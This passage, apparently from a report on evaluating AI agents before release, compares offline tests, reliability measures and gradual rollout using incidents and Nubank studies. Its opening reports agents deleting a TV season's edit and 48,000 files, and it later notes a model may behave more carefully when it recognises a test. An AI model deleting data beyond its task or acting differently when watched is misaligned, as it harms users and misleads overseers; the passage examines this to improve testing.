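Another agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The reports don't establish whether anyone had tested the agent for this, but restricting its access would again have been more dependable than testing. Watching an agent may be too slow to prevent a deletion. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes one, allegedly by Claude Code, that took less than two minutes.

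Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) describe a better-documented failure in their own product, LiteLLM, which passes requests from agents to companies that host language models. From July 4 to July 10, 2026, two versions of LiteLLM broke caching for Claude Code sessions that ran through Amazon's Bedrock service. The replies were still correct, but for the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate in active sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and teams' daily spending doubled or tripled.

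An accuracy threshold can't detect this fault. Resource consistency could miss it too, because it measures only how much costs vary, so the shop needs a separate limit on the average cost per trial. The shop wouldn't need many trials to notice that costs had tripled, but the conversations would have to be long enough to use the cache and go through the same software as real requests.

### Which failures each method finds

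The table assumes one trial per task for the input-output test and the Princeton protocol for the reliability measures. Its entries are inferences.

| Failure | Input-output test | Reliability measures | Rollout and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result every time | Yes, if the suite has such a task | Yes, but repeats add little | Yes, if someone checks results |
| Occasional failure | Lowers the average but doesn't show which tasks are unreliable | Yes, through repeated trials | Yes, with enough requests |
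| Sensitivity to wording | Only for wordings in the suite | Yes, through reworded requests | Yes, if someone compares failures by wording |
| Tool faults | Only if a task includes one | Yes, for the kinds of fault injected | Only when a tool fails |
| Skipped procedure | Only with a check on the path or a record in the database | Yes, if the judge has the rule | Only if someone checks trajectories |
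| Rare severe action | Seldom, and it counts as one failure | Seldom, but one case can block the release | Usually after the harm |
| Cost spike | Only with a limit on average cost | Only if costs become more uneven | Yes, from the bill |
| Long-session state | Only with long or interrupted tasks | Only with long or interrupted tasks | Yes, if someone looks at those sessions separately |
| Shift in user requests | No | No | Yes, if someone compares requests with the suite |

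The reliability measures have the clearest advantage in catching occasional failures, failures caused by changes in wording, and failures caused by tool faults. Of the incidents above, only Operator's missing confirmation clearly fits one of those categories. Such failures may still be common in production, because they are less likely to become public. A deleted database makes the news and a bug that affects thousands of programmers gets a public explanation, but a customer whose refund fails one time in ten may just try again.

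Long sessions can also go wrong without a caching bug. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat became argumentative and emotional during extended conversations, and Microsoft limited their length in response. Rabanser and colleagues say that consistency measures would capture this kind of drift. But repeating short tasks wouldn't reveal it, so the test conversations would have to be as long as the ones that went wrong.

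### Situations missing from the suite

Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle, and in one week 300 customers ask for refunds on kettles that still work. None of the shop's 100 test tasks mentions a recall. An agent that follows the ordinary returns policy might refuse all 300 requests consistently and with full confidence, however customers word them.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals, because databases, tools and documents change after a release. For the recall, the shop would also need new tasks. It could sort each week's requests by subject and write tasks for any subject missing from the suite.

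Testing an agent on tasks taken from real work helps, but the results don't carry over well from one kind of work to another. *AlphaEval* (2026) drew its tasks from companies that use agents in their core business. The best combination of model and harness scored 64 out of 100, and scores by field ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources. A software company's good results with an agent are therefore weak evidence about how the same agent would handle refunds.

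A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would with real customers. Both methods would then overstate how well it follows rules, and running more trials wouldn't correct this. The shop can make its test customers and orders look realistic, and compare how often the agent skips the identity check in tests and in production.

### What gradual rollout and monitoring add

In a gradual rollout, the shop sends a small share of requests to the new version and raises the share in steps. If the shop assigns customers to versions at random, the rollout is also an A/B test. Monitoring means tracking errors, costs and complaints for as long as the version is in use.

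*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank starts new versions of its customer-service agents on 1–5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, errors and how often the agent passes customers to staff. In one live test, satisfaction rose but the share of customers served without staff fell by 1.5 percentage points, because some requests to the language model temporarily failed. A test suite won't reveal this problem if it runs when those requests are succeeding.

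With a random control group for each of its three changes, Anthropic could probably have measured their effects separately. The changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first the company couldn't tell them from normal variation in feedback. The caching bug's effect might still have been too diluted to see in an overall average, but it should have been visible among sessions idle for more than an hour.

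Anthropic now plans to test changes that might reduce quality with a broader suite, run them for a soak period before wider release, and roll them out gradually. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

Testing a new version on live requests means some customers get worse results. Suppose the shop gives 5% of its 1,000 daily requests to a version that succeeds 80% of the time instead of 90%. The old version handles the other 950, so the shop knows its success rate well and needs only about 100 requests to detect the drop. That takes two days, and about ten more customers get a wrong result than with the old version. With a 1% share, detection takes ten days, and the number of extra wrong results is still about ten. The smaller share mainly helps with faults that are obvious from the first case or two, because fewer customers run into them before someone can stop the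 rollout.

Small declines take much longer to detect. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 88% takes about 2,100 requests, or six weeks at a 5% share, and the agent makes 42 extra failures in that time. Very rare harms may not appear during the rollout at all. If the agent pays a stranger in one request out of 4,000, this will happen about once every 80 days at a 5% share, so the shop would probably complete the rollout without seeing a case. After full release, it would happen every four days.

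These calculations also assume that the shop can tell which live requests failed, but real requests come without an answer key. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that succeeds if the customer doesn't need a person and doesn't get in touch again within seven days, which means every result arrives a week late.

Satisfaction surveys are faster, but the customers that Bodhwani and colleagues simulated often seemed satisfied when the agent had failed. Gupta and colleagues note that a team can also raise satisfaction with the agent by passing difficult cases to staff, so the shop should track how often that happens alongside satisfaction. It should also have someone check a random sample of live refunds against the order records.

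### Whether test scores predict production results

If test scores reliably predicted production results, the shop could expose fewer customers to bad versions. Few published studies test whether scores predict production results for agents, and the two most relevant both come from Nubank.

Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer offline checks tended to get higher customer satisfaction scores. The two with the largest offline improvements, about 20 to 25 percentage points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, about 37 points. One version that barely improved offline gained almost nothing in production.

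These differences are much larger than the ones a release gate usually has to detect. The first version could only search for information or pass the customer to a person, while later ones could track deliveries and reissue cards. The team also dropped versions that scored poorly offline, so nobody knows how customers would have rated them.

*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) used simulated customers to test four released versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent. An LLM judge's scores for the simulated conversations correlated at 0.74 with its scores for real ones. The simulation identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. With only four versions, two unrelated sets of scores would correlate this strongly about 13% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the simulator, since a simpler one ranked the best version worst.

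The same team also used simulation to choose a new model for the agent's successor. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B left fewer conversations incomplete than the model in use (22.6% versus 37.6%) but failed a check of how it retrieved information far more often (35.2% versus 2.4%). The team improved the prompt and then ran an A/B test, in which the share of customers served without staff rose by 8.8 percentage points and satisfaction didn't change significantly. Through simulation, the team had found a good candidate and a weakness to fix, but they needed the live test to learn whether customers would be better off.

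Alcobaça and colleagues point out that their simulation uses imitations of the tools that change data, so it doesn't test the bank's own systems, response times or stored state. The simulation could therefore have missed a fault like Claude Code's caching bug.

*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an LLM judge's overall scores and the results of A/B tests. This is only indirect evidence for release gates, because the judge scored an agent's proposed business strategies, not versions of an agent.

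According to Schultzberg, a team could release on test scores alone only if, across many past changes of the same kind, changes in the test score predicted changes in what happens to customers. It isn't enough for a judge to agree with people about individual replies.

Errors in measuring the test score and the effect on customers can hide the relationship between them. In Schultzberg's worked example, the true effect on the test score explains 60% of the variation in the true effect on customers, but a team using the raw measurements would see only 24%. Even if the team knew the true relationship and accepted a 10% risk of releasing a version that doesn't help customers, it could release without an A/B test only if the score rose by at least 2.94 points. It could reject without one only if the score fell by at least 3.02 points. These rules would settle 20% of changes, and the rest would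 still need an A/B test.

Learning the relationship also requires a long record of past changes. The example uses 200, which would take the shop almost four years to collect at one release a week.

Schultzberg then tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the website Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the headlines' effect on clicks, so the method required an A/B test for every change. Clarity and clicks are different goals, and a refund test is much closer to what customers want. But the judge's ratings were already precise, so a more precise test wouldn't have predicted clicks much better.

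Once the shop lets a gate release versions without A/B tests, it stops learning whether its scores still predict anything. Schultzberg therefore recommends running A/B tests on a random share of the versions that pass the gate. The shop could, for example, keep some customers on the old version for a few weeks after one release in five. Testing some rejected versions as well would show how many good ones the gate holds back, but it would give some customers versions that the shop expects to be worse.
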